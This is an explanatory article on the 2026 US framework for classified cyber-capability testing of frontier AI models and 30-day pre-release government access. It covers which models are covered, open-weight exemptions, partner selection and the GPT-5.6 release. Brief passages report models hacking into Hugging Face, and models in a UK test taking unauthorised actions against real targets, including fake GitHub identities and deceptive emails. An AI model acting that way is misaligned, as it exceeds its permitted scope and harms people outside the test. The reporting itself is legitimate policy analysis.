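# Cyber capability testing and 30-day pre-release access under the 2026 White House framework for frontier AI models

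## How the framework came about and what is known of it

The 2026 White House framework for frontier AI models is a voluntary arrangement between the US government and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence. A developer whose model is unusually capable at computer security work can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with a few outside organisations, which the developer and officials choose together. President Donald Trump told agencies to design the arrangement in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long. The White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline, but it has not published the text.

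A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Developers do not usually build these models for hacking, but models that get better at programming tend to get better at hacking too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement that set off much of what follows, attributed the security abilities of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning.

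A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Mythos Preview, for example, found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers. The exploit chained them together to give someone with an ordinary user's access complete control of the machine. A zero-day is a flaw that the program's makers do not yet know about, so no patch for it exists.

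Attackers and defenders both start by looking for flaws in software. Whoever finds one can report it to the software's maintainers, who then write a patch, or can keep quiet and write an exploit. For a long time a shortage of experts slowed both sides, and serious flaws went unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic argued that models of this kind sharply cut the cost and expertise needed to find and exploit flaws. This helps defenders if they can search their own code first, which is the case for early access. If attackers get the same model on the same day, defenders are worse off, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw and patches take time to reach the machines that need them.

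### From Mythos Preview to the August briefing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive capabilities with US officials. The later order's "trusted partners" arrangement closely resembles Anthropic's, except that the government helps choose the partners.

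The announcement came under an administration that had taken office opposed to this sort of oversight. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that by early May 2026 the White House was weighing an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models before release. Some officials preferred a narrower system, which soon prevailed, in which the government saw new models first but could not block them. On May 8, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported that the draft would not require government approval.

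The draft sent to industry later that month set a period of 90 days, which some coverage made sound like an obligation. Both SiliconANGLE (2026) and Axios' *Scoop* of May 20 gave the period as "at least" 90 days before release, although Axios, working from a readout of the draft, called the framework voluntary in the same sentence. The leaked text points clearly towards a voluntary scheme with a 90-day maximum. According to Gizmodo's *Here's the executive order on AI that gave Trump cold feet*, companies would voluntarily have given access for up to 90 days before wider release, and the draft strongly stressed that this was voluntary. The reports of compulsory vetting fit the options under discussion at the start of May better than they fit this draft.

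Trump was due to sign the order on the afternoon of Thursday, May 21. About three hours beforehand, with some of the invited executives already in the air, the White House called off the ceremony, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. Trump told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying it "could have been a blocker". He also spoke of protecting the American lead over China. Other explanations come from unnamed sources and could all be true alongside his. Some of Nextgov's sources said in *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) that several chief executives could not attend. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks as opponents of the order and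 OpenAI as a supporter.

Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version in private. BGR Group, a Washington lobbying firm, compared it with the May draft and found two notable differences. The signed version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the drafters must consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the signed version "practically the same document". Lobbying firms have clients with a stake in how such changes look, but outsiders can check this comparison. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) noted that Politico put the seven-page draft online on May 22.

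The agencies then had 60 days. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4 officials held staff-level meetings in Washington to take a wider group of companies through the framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms among those present. Officials told them that the text would stay private and, according to Semafor, that a public event to promote it would follow later in the month. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies learned nothing of the contents. The timing was awkward because OpenAI had confirmed in July that its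 models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and it disclosed two more breaches within hours of the meetings.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

Section 3, headed "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", has three parts.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not quantify or describe the threshold, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed this omission among the matters Congress might want to consider.

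Section 3(b), the basis of the framework, provides for a voluntary scheme in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the trusted partners. Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, although news reports, including NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, often describe it as running up to public release. The order sets no length for the stage between partner release and public launch, so a model that goes through the whole process could reach the public well over 30 days after the government first sees it.

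Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves any authority agencies already hold under other laws.

Three departments share the job of building the benchmark and the framework, and three other offices advise them.

| Office | What it ordinarily does | Its part in section 3 |
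|---|---|---|
| Treasury Department | Manages federal finances and works with banks on their security | Builds the benchmark and the framework jointly with the NSA and CISA |
| National Security Agency (NSA), in the Department of War (the Defense Department) | Gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the most sensitive government systems | Joint builder; its director decides what counts as covered |
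| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in Homeland Security | Defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Joint builder; its director advises the NSA director on that decision |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), in the White House | Coordinates national cybersecurity policy | Advises on the design and on the NSA director's decision |
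| Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Advises the president on science and technology | Advises on the design and on the NSA director's decision |
| Commerce Department, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Develops measurement methods and technical standards | Advises on the design |

The order does not mention by name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST unit that already tests AI models under agreements with their developers. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, is also missing from the list of those the NSA director must consult before deciding what is covered. Other agencies can still take part "as appropriate", so CAISI may well do some of the work, but the order does not guarantee it a role and leaves the decision on coverage to an intelligence agency.

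The rest of the order is mostly about defence. Section 2 gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian government networks and to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Defenders may therefore use the same designated models that officials examine. Section 4 makes prosecuting AI-assisted computer crime a priority.

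### What exists of the framework

In September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records on the framework, and on October 30 ONCD gave it an index of what the government was withholding. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the index includes a Word file from July 31, 2026, that is seven pages long and has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". It separately lists a draft executive order, also seven pages long, dated May 24, three days after the cancelled signing.

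Forlini wrote of the August briefing that the companies had reviewed a "current draft" and that it was unclear whether the text was final. The document's July date, one day before the deadline, fits the official's statement that the work was complete, though officials may have revised it since. The document has only seven pages to cover how a developer asks for a designation, how the government protects a model in its care and how the two sides pick partners. That leaves little room for test procedures, which are probably in the separate classified benchmark.

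People briefed on the August 4 meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework applies to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not define those capabilities or risks.

### Four kinds of evidence

The most reliable claims about the framework are those based on the published order, because anyone can check them against the text. The order shows which agencies were told to design the framework and what limits they worked under, but not what they wrote. For example, it sets the 30-day maximum, but it does not establish whether the framework lets a developer offer ten days.

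Court filings are the government's own statements, and a judge may test them, so they are good evidence for simple facts such as a title, a date or a page count. But this type of index describes records without disclosing them, which makes it poor evidence of their substance. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the useful material blacked out in an earlier 132-page release from the same case. Bot Mutiny is a small site, but Protect Democracy has posted the October letter and index, and The Information separately reported the refusal in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

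Almost everything else about the terms comes from press accounts that rely on unnamed people, most of whom apparently attended the briefing or heard about it from someone who did. Axios, Fortune and Semafor are established outlets and their reports broadly agree, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they may have spoken to some of the same people. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), for example, combined earlier reports with the account of one person familiar with the briefing. The unnamed sources were also describing the text as it stood in early August.

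There is no direct public evidence about the testing itself because the benchmark is classified. Outsiders can reason from comparable public work, such as the evaluations that developers publish for their own models and those of CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models. This work shows how competent testers measure a model's ability to find flaws or break into a network, and which mistakes they tend to make. The NSA faces the same technical problems and may use similar methods. It may also have tests, targets and computing resources that no public evaluator has.

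## Which models are covered

The order makes cyber capability the only criterion for a "covered frontier model". It does not mention a model's size, price or number of users.

### How a model gets the designation

The process begins when a developer asks whether its model is covered. The order does not require it to ask, and officials have no deadline for answering. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises technology companies, warned that the missing deadline could make development harder to plan. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's access to a covered model, not to the time officials spend deciding whether a model is covered. An answer can also go out of date because developers keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so a model that is not covered in March might be covered in May.

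Officials then measure the model's cyber capability with the classified benchmark, a set of scored tasks that lets testers compare models with each other or with a fixed threshold. The order requires the agencies to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not define the phrase, and Wilson Sonsini expects a definition to emerge only inside the classified process. The definition could cover finding unknown flaws, writing exploits for known ones, or taking over a whole network without human help. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so the choice of tasks may matter as much as the passing score.

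Officials need some access to a model to run the benchmark on it, but section 3(b) provides for access only to models that are already covered. A developer might first hand over its own test results or allow a short preliminary test, but the order does not specify which.

The NSA director then decides, and the officials the director must consult have no veto. The Federal Register text is slightly ambiguous about what the director decides. The sentence giving the director "such a determination" follows a clause about setting the threshold, so it could refer to setting the threshold, judging individual models, or both. Wilson Sonsini took it to include individual models. The difference is probably small in practice, because whoever sets the threshold largely determines which models cross it.

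Because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", a company might learn that its model is covered without learning the score, the threshold or the tasks that led to the designation. Wilson Sonsini concluded that participating developers have little ability to challenge a designation. A challenge is harder still because, under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

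### Capability and computing power

The previous federal rule of this kind, section 4.2(b) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, covered models according to how much computing was used to train them. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Both figures were provisional until the Commerce Department set its own. Companies training a model above the threshold had to tell the government about their plans, security measures and safety test results. This requirement ended when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, a client note from the law firm Jenner & Block, suggested that the new benchmark could signal a move away from computing thresholds.

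Regulators chose computing power as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. But two models trained with the same amount can have very different capabilities.

In a hypothetical example, companies A and B each spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations training a model. (By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so this is about enough for 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion fragments.) Company A spends the whole budget on general text. Company B reserves the last tenth for practice on programming and security problems, with software checking each answer. Company C has a smaller budget but trains more efficiently, partly on the outputs of a stronger model. In this example, the government's benchmark is scored out of 100, and a model is covered if it scores 60 or more.

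| Invented model | Training operations | Benchmark score | Above the 2023 computing line? | Above the capability line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | 38 | Yes | No |
| B | 1.2 × 10^26 | 71 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.5 × 10^26 | 66 | No | Yes |

Under the computing rule, the government learns about model A, which has little hacking ability, but not about model C, which is good at hacking. The capability rule covers C and leaves out A. This is the main argument for the 2026 approach, and it is a good one if the concern is specifically hacking.

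The computing rule had practical advantages, though. A company could use a public calculation to work out whether its model would be covered before training started, and an outsider could roughly check the answer from the hardware and training time. Under a capability rule, nobody knows the result until someone has built and tested the model. The score also depends on the testers' effort and skill, so Model A might cross the threshold if a more skilled team tested it. Because the threshold is also secret, a developer cannot run the official test itself and has to guess or ask.

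The order requires the agencies to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so the threshold for coverage may change. If it stays the same while models improve, nearly every new frontier model will eventually be covered. If the agencies raise it, models with abilities that alarmed officials in 2026 could later be released without review.

### The definition reported in August

After the August 4 briefing, Axios reported that the framework covers models that are closed-source, state-of-the-art and a national security risk. That definition does not explain the last two terms or mention cyber capability. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report from the same day, gave a narrower definition that is closer to the order.

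| | The order | Axios' sources | Wall Street Journal's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities that count | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | Capabilities that pose national security risks | Cybersecurity and hacking |
| Level required | A threshold on a classified benchmark | State of the art | State of the art on performance benchmarks |
| Form of release | No limit | Closed models only | Closed, proprietary models only |
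| Developer's country | No limit | Not reported | United States |

A closed American model that leads the field in hacking would be covered under all three accounts. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not apply to SpaceX and Meta.

"National security risks" is a broader phrase than the order's, since a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would pose such a risk even if it were bad at hacking. If officials use the phrase in its ordinary sense, the framework covers more than the order's benchmark can measure. If they mean only security risks that come from cyber capability, the framework and the order don't conflict.

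"State of the art" is also a relative standard, while a threshold can be absolute. Suppose that a year from now a fourth company matches what Mythos Preview could do in April 2026. Its model would find the same flaws and write the same exploits, but it would be well behind the leaders and arguably not state of the art. A relative standard would therefore leave out a model that a fixed threshold would cover. People outside the process cannot tell whether Meta and SpaceX might be exempt because their models fall below a fixed threshold or because other companies' models are better. Ramkumar's sources thought that developers and the White House could interpret "state of the art" differently.

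The most likely explanation is that the framework describes covered models in general terms and the classified benchmark determines which models qualify. The sources were recounting a briefing and may have condensed the text. If the two documents conflict, the order should prevail, since the agencies wrote the framework under its authority. The restriction to closed models is harder to explain as loose paraphrase, because the order offers the process to "developers" without distinguishing between closed and open models.

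### Open-weight models

An open-weight model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. Axios and Ramkumar reported that the framework excludes such models, as did Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios, the text also includes an explicit clause that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. The exclusion is one of the better-supported facts about the framework because three newsrooms reported it within a day, though they may have shared some sources.

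Before release, every model is on its developer's own computers, and nobody else can download it. To apply the exclusion, the government can therefore tell an open model from a closed one only by the developer's release plans, which may change.

Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration wanted more American open models after a summer of concern about Chinese ones. In July, while Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) pointed out that none of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model. Nvidia develops open models and sells the chips that run them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August briefing. Axios reported that Nvidia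 staff took part in the briefing, where open models came up. None of this proves that lobbying produced the exemption.

Part of the case for leaving open models out is that a government can do little with the results of a review once the weights are published. When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can tighten the safeguards, watch for suspicious use or cut off a customer, before or after launch. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this, and it cannot recall the copies. Khawam (2026) makes the same point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, and argues that export controls still work only at certain chokepoints. Rules for open models already in circulation would therefore achieve little.

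Supporters can also argue that a review of open models in general would in practice slow down only the American ones. Competing Chinese laboratories publish many of the best open models and have no reason to take part in a voluntary American scheme.

Another argument is that if open models trail closed ones, a closed model with similar abilities will usually have gone through review first, and defenders will have had time to patch the vulnerabilities it found. How much time they would have is uncertain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a Tsinghua University master's thesis (Zhang, 2026), cites an estimate of six months to a year from the research group Epoch AI. A more recent report by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, put the lag at two to five months, according to *Open source* by the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Both figures are general, and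 the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer.

Critics can reply that if nobody can withdraw a published model, a review can change something only in the weeks before publication. Zhang argues that testing before release matters more when release is irreversible, because malicious users can switch off external filters and retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals without the developer seeing. The exemption also creates a poor incentive, because a company whose model is near the threshold for coverage could avoid review by publishing the weights, which is the riskier way to release it. Few companies would give away a leading product to save 30 days, so this is probably a minor problem, but the rule still treats the less controllable kind of release more leniently.

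On balance, the argument about foreign laboratories explains why the framework cannot reach Chinese models, but it is a weaker reason to exempt American open models, which the government could review before release as easily as closed ones. The exemption for American open models depends mostly on their lag behind closed models, and it becomes harder to defend as that lag shrinks.

Officials seem aware of this. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported that officials told companies at the August 4 briefing they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese state news agency report drawing on American coverage, also said open models might face review later if their capabilities advanced sharply. An extension would not contradict the clause Axios described, because that clause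 protects open models after release and the review would take place before release.

It is unclear whether officials had acted on the idea by December 2026. The version of the framework in the court index dates from July 31, before the briefing, so it would not show any later change. Because the text is private, the agencies could amend it without telling anyone except the companies concerned.

### Chinese models

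Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI policy at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", advanced open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*). He sees the framework as a way to cooperate before release, and restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight over access and government purchasing. A source familiar with the discussions added that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about doing so.

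The exemption still affects competition with China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the treatment of open models could give Chinese developers a boost that the administration probably does not want. The size of any boost is hard to judge. American open models are also exempt, so Chinese open models gain an advantage only over closed American models, which may reach the market a month later.

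The security problem is more serious. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed their spread to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and found no open American alternative that could compete on price and performance. It also warned that the models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

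The government can still test these models, because section 3(a) doesn't limit the benchmark to models that developers submit, and the NSA can download an open model on the day it comes out. But attackers can download it the same day, so with Chinese models the government loses the head start that the framework is meant to provide.

The House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. One way to extract them is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. If distillation passes on hacking skills, a closed model could be reviewed and launched with safeguards, and some of its abilities could reappear months later in an open model that had neither.

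Officials have considered other tools for Chinese models. Axios listed an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, an official advisory against using the models, and the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign organisations that American companies cannot supply without a licence. The newsletter article *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on that list by mid-October. It described a mixture of procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead.

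### Smaller American developers

Most small AI companies will probably never have a covered model. Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems. This could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they can launch products without a month of government review.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that some smaller and open-source laboratories have the opposite worry. They fear that customers will come to see reviewed models as "government-approved" and avoid the rest. A bank choosing a model to search its own code for flaws might reasonably prefer one that the NSA has examined, even though a designation means that a model is unusually capable of hacking and does not certify that it is safe. Volunteering for review may not be an option for companies with open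 models. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models.

How much this matters depends on whether the government or the developers publicize the designation, and it is too early to tell. A more immediate disadvantage is lack of information. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the August preview largely left out open-source developers, so the companies that know the rules are mostly large ones. Some who did attend learned little. The Daily Signal's sources said that parts of the industry felt they had received little guidance, while others attributed this to a framework that will change with the technology.

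A small company with an unexpectedly capable closed model is in the most difficult position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have commented on a draft and can assume that their best models are covered. The small company has seen neither the definition nor the benchmark, and a month's delay may cost it more if it has only one product. It can ask the government whether its model qualifies, as section 3(b) intends, but it doesn't know how long an answer will take or what officials will want to see first.

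## What developers hand over and what happens in the 30 days

A developer with a covered model goes through six steps, from asking the government about the model to releasing it to the public. The order outlines the first four. Section 3(b) mentions the fifth, partner release, only as the event that ends the review window, and does not mention the sixth, general release.

| Step | Stated in the order | Reported, or described in court filings | Unknown |
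|---|---|---|---|
| Designation | The developer can ask; the NSA director decides | Closed, state-of-the-art models only | How long an answer takes and what evidence officials need |
| Hand-over | Access comes with confidentiality, security and intellectual-property protections | Versions as close to launch as possible | Whether the government gets an interface, a version without safeguards, or the weights |
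| Government access | Up to 30 days before the planned partner release | High-security environments, detailed access logs, officials from several offices | Which tests they run and what they keep afterwards |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government choose together | Names come from developers' customer lists | The criteria, and who has the last word |
| Partner release | Comes after the review window | About 20 partners for GPT-5.6, before the framework existed | How long it lasts |
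| General release | Section 3 authorises no mandatory approval | 13 days after partner release for GPT-5.6 | Whether officials can ask for more time |

The steps can overlap. A developer could agree its partner list with officials while they are still testing the model, which would save time.

### When the 30 days start and end

The Federal Register text allows the government access for "up to 30 days before [developers] plan to release such models" to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is also a trusted partner and sees the model first.

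Suppose a developer plans to release a model to its partners on October 1. The government can get access on September 1 at the earliest, but 30 days is a maximum, so the developer might not offer access until September 17. If the partners then have the model to themselves for three weeks, general release falls on October 22, 51 days after the government could first have had access.

Some reports, including Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) and WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, count the 30 days back from public release. By that count, the government's access in this example would start on September 22, only nine days before the partners get the model.

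The 30-day period depends on the planned release date, which may change. If a developer postpones partner release from October 1 to October 10, the order does not specify whether officials keep their access for the extra nine days. It also does not require officials to stop using the model once partners have it. Section 2 directs CISA to help agencies obtain covered models where appropriate, so some agencies may keep using the model.

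### What "access" could mean

The order does not define "access". The three main possibilities differ a good deal in what testers can learn and what could leak.

The most limited form of access is through an interface. The model stays on the developer's computers, and testers send it requests as a paying customer would. They can connect it to their own hacking tools and point it at a cyber range, an isolated imitation of a real network. This works well for testing whether the safeguards hold but poorly for measuring the model's underlying ability, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The developer risks less than the government, whose requests pass through the company's systems. Running a classified benchmark this way could reveal its tasks to staff without security clearance.

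A developer could also provide a version without safeguards, by switching off the filters around the model or supplying a copy not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers then see roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the protections. In July, the UK AI Security Institute tested two models with key cyber-safety filters off and internet access on. Nolan reported that the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. The institute's researchers do not fully understand why the models moved from the test environment to real targets. Anyone who stole a tester's login to a version without safeguards would also get a more dangerous tool than an ordinary account provides.

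The third possibility is that the developer hands over the model's weights. The NSA could then run the model on machines with no outside connection and keep its test tasks to itself. It could also retrain the model to see how easily its refusals can be removed, study its internal workings, or repeat a test months later. It would need a lot of specialised hardware and probably the developer's help to get the model running. The danger is theft, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

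The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. It also said participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of their own attack tests. Developers may therefore hand over documents as well as a model.

Public sources do not show which form officials ask for. People briefed on the framework told Axios that models would be "stored" in high-security environments. This could mean that the government holds the weights, or that the developer installs and controls an isolated server. An isolated installation with the filters off would be a sensible compromise, because the NSA could run secret tests on it without keeping a permanent copy of the model, but there is no public evidence that the agencies chose it.

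### The reported conditions

Section 3(b)(ii) requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or misuses the model. It also requires limits on use and disclosure.

According to Axios, officials at the August 4 briefing encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they would release. Testing a near-final model makes the results less likely to go out of date, but leaves less time to act on them. A developer that learns of a problem three weeks before launch can tighten its filters or restrict some accounts, but it probably can't retrain the model and keep its launch date.

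The same sources described detailed logs of who uses the model and a review by officials from various parts of the administration instead of a single office. Logs would help investigators trace a leak. Spreading the work across offices brings in more expertise but also gives more people access to an unreleased product.

The least clear condition is the limit on staff access. Axios reported that during the 30 days "employees would be limited from accessing models", but did not specify whose employees. Nolan thought this seemed to mean the developer's own staff, who would have to restrict their use of the model while the government examined it. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, also refers to "company employees", but it cites only the Axios report, so it adds no independent evidence.

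If Nolan is right, the condition matters a great deal because AI companies use their best models internally for months before release, and rules about release do not cover that use. Nolan noted that an unreleased model was partly responsible for OpenAI's recent breaches.

The sentence could equally refer to government employees, and this reading fits the order better. The order's protections apply to the government's access, and it does not mention a developer's internal use. Axios also listed the limit alongside secure storage and access logs, which are ordinary precautions for handling someone else's property. And a developer's engineers need to work with a model in its last month to finish its safeguards and fix the problems testers find. A partial limit on company staff is still possible, and only the text of the framework could settle this.

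### Who chooses the trusted partners

Under section 3(b)(iii), a developer can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". The purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, such as power, water, hospitals and banking. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners and does not specify who decides if the two sides disagree. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

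The best evidence of how trusted partners are selected is the index that ONCD gave Protect Democracy on October 30. Bot Mutiny reported that it lists 28 withheld records, totaling 46 pages and dated from June 25 to September 17, 2026. Nearly all are emails to AI companies, and one is a letter from the Commerce Department. The index describes the records as identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld them partly because the names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD.

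This suggests that a developer proposes customers and officials clear them. This is quick because the customers already have contracts and accounts, but it favours organisations that buy from the leading AI companies. A rural hospital or a small water utility may not be on any list, although section 2 of the order identifies such operators as needing help.

The number of records reveals little about the number of partners, since one email could name a single company or fifty. The first record, dated June 25, is more than a month older than the July 31 framework document, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported two restricted releases the next day: OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted organisations, and Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to release Mythos 5, which it had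 withdrawn two weeks earlier, to a small approved group. The earliest records probably concern one or both of these models, and the Commerce letter would fit Mythos 5. The latest date shows that officials continued to clear partners after completing the framework.

The index uses the term "covered model" even for records from June, more than a month before the agencies' deadline to finish the benchmark that defines it. Either the NSA director had an interim way to designate models, or officials used the label loosely when they compiled the index in October.

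### GOLD EAGLE and the defensive use of early access

Early access protects software only if someone patches the flaws a model finds. The government's main channel for this is GOLD EAGLE, the vulnerability clearinghouse that section 2(d) of the order required the Treasury to set up. The White House (2026) announced it on July 14 and said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws.

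Suppose a bank with early access searches its payment system and finds a serious flaw in an open-source program that thousands of other companies use. It reports the flaw to the clearinghouse, which checks that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. Engineers from government and industry then judge how urgent it is and help the program's maintainers write a patch. Finally, the clearinghouse alerts others who run the program. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior official described this sequence to reporters and said that the search would also use closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.

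The order does not require anyone to report flaws found during the review window to GOLD EAGLE. This matters because the NSA can use unpatched flaws to break into foreign computers as part of its intelligence work. The government has long had an internal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret, but the order does not mention it. WIRED described the window as a way to give officials time to identify and address vulnerabilities, but the public cannot tell what officials do with any they find.

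Capacity is another problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, warned that AI may soon find more flaws than agencies can patch quickly, which would force them to deal only with the most severe. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs the system that receives reports to GOLD EAGLE. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the institute's coordination centre lacked the funding for enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for review, possibly longer than the 30-day window. She also pointed out that a central store of unpatched flaws is an attractive target for hackers.

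Others doubted the need for a government clearinghouse. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI security company Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maintainers and saw the clearinghouse as a place to take flaws that need national coordination. That role is narrower than the one the White House described, but it suits trusted partners, whose discoveries will often affect many other organisations.

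GOLD EAGLE also depends on a 2015 law that protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about cyber threats. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. It was due to expire on September 30, and Protect Democracy's September 1 filing described a Senate bill that would extend it only until December 11.

### The release of GPT-5.6

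The best-documented example of a staged release began before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes a source who said OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models were withdrawn on June 12. Officials had been able to preview the model's capabilities. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked OpenAI to restrict the release to a few government-approved partners. The source said they did so because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate.

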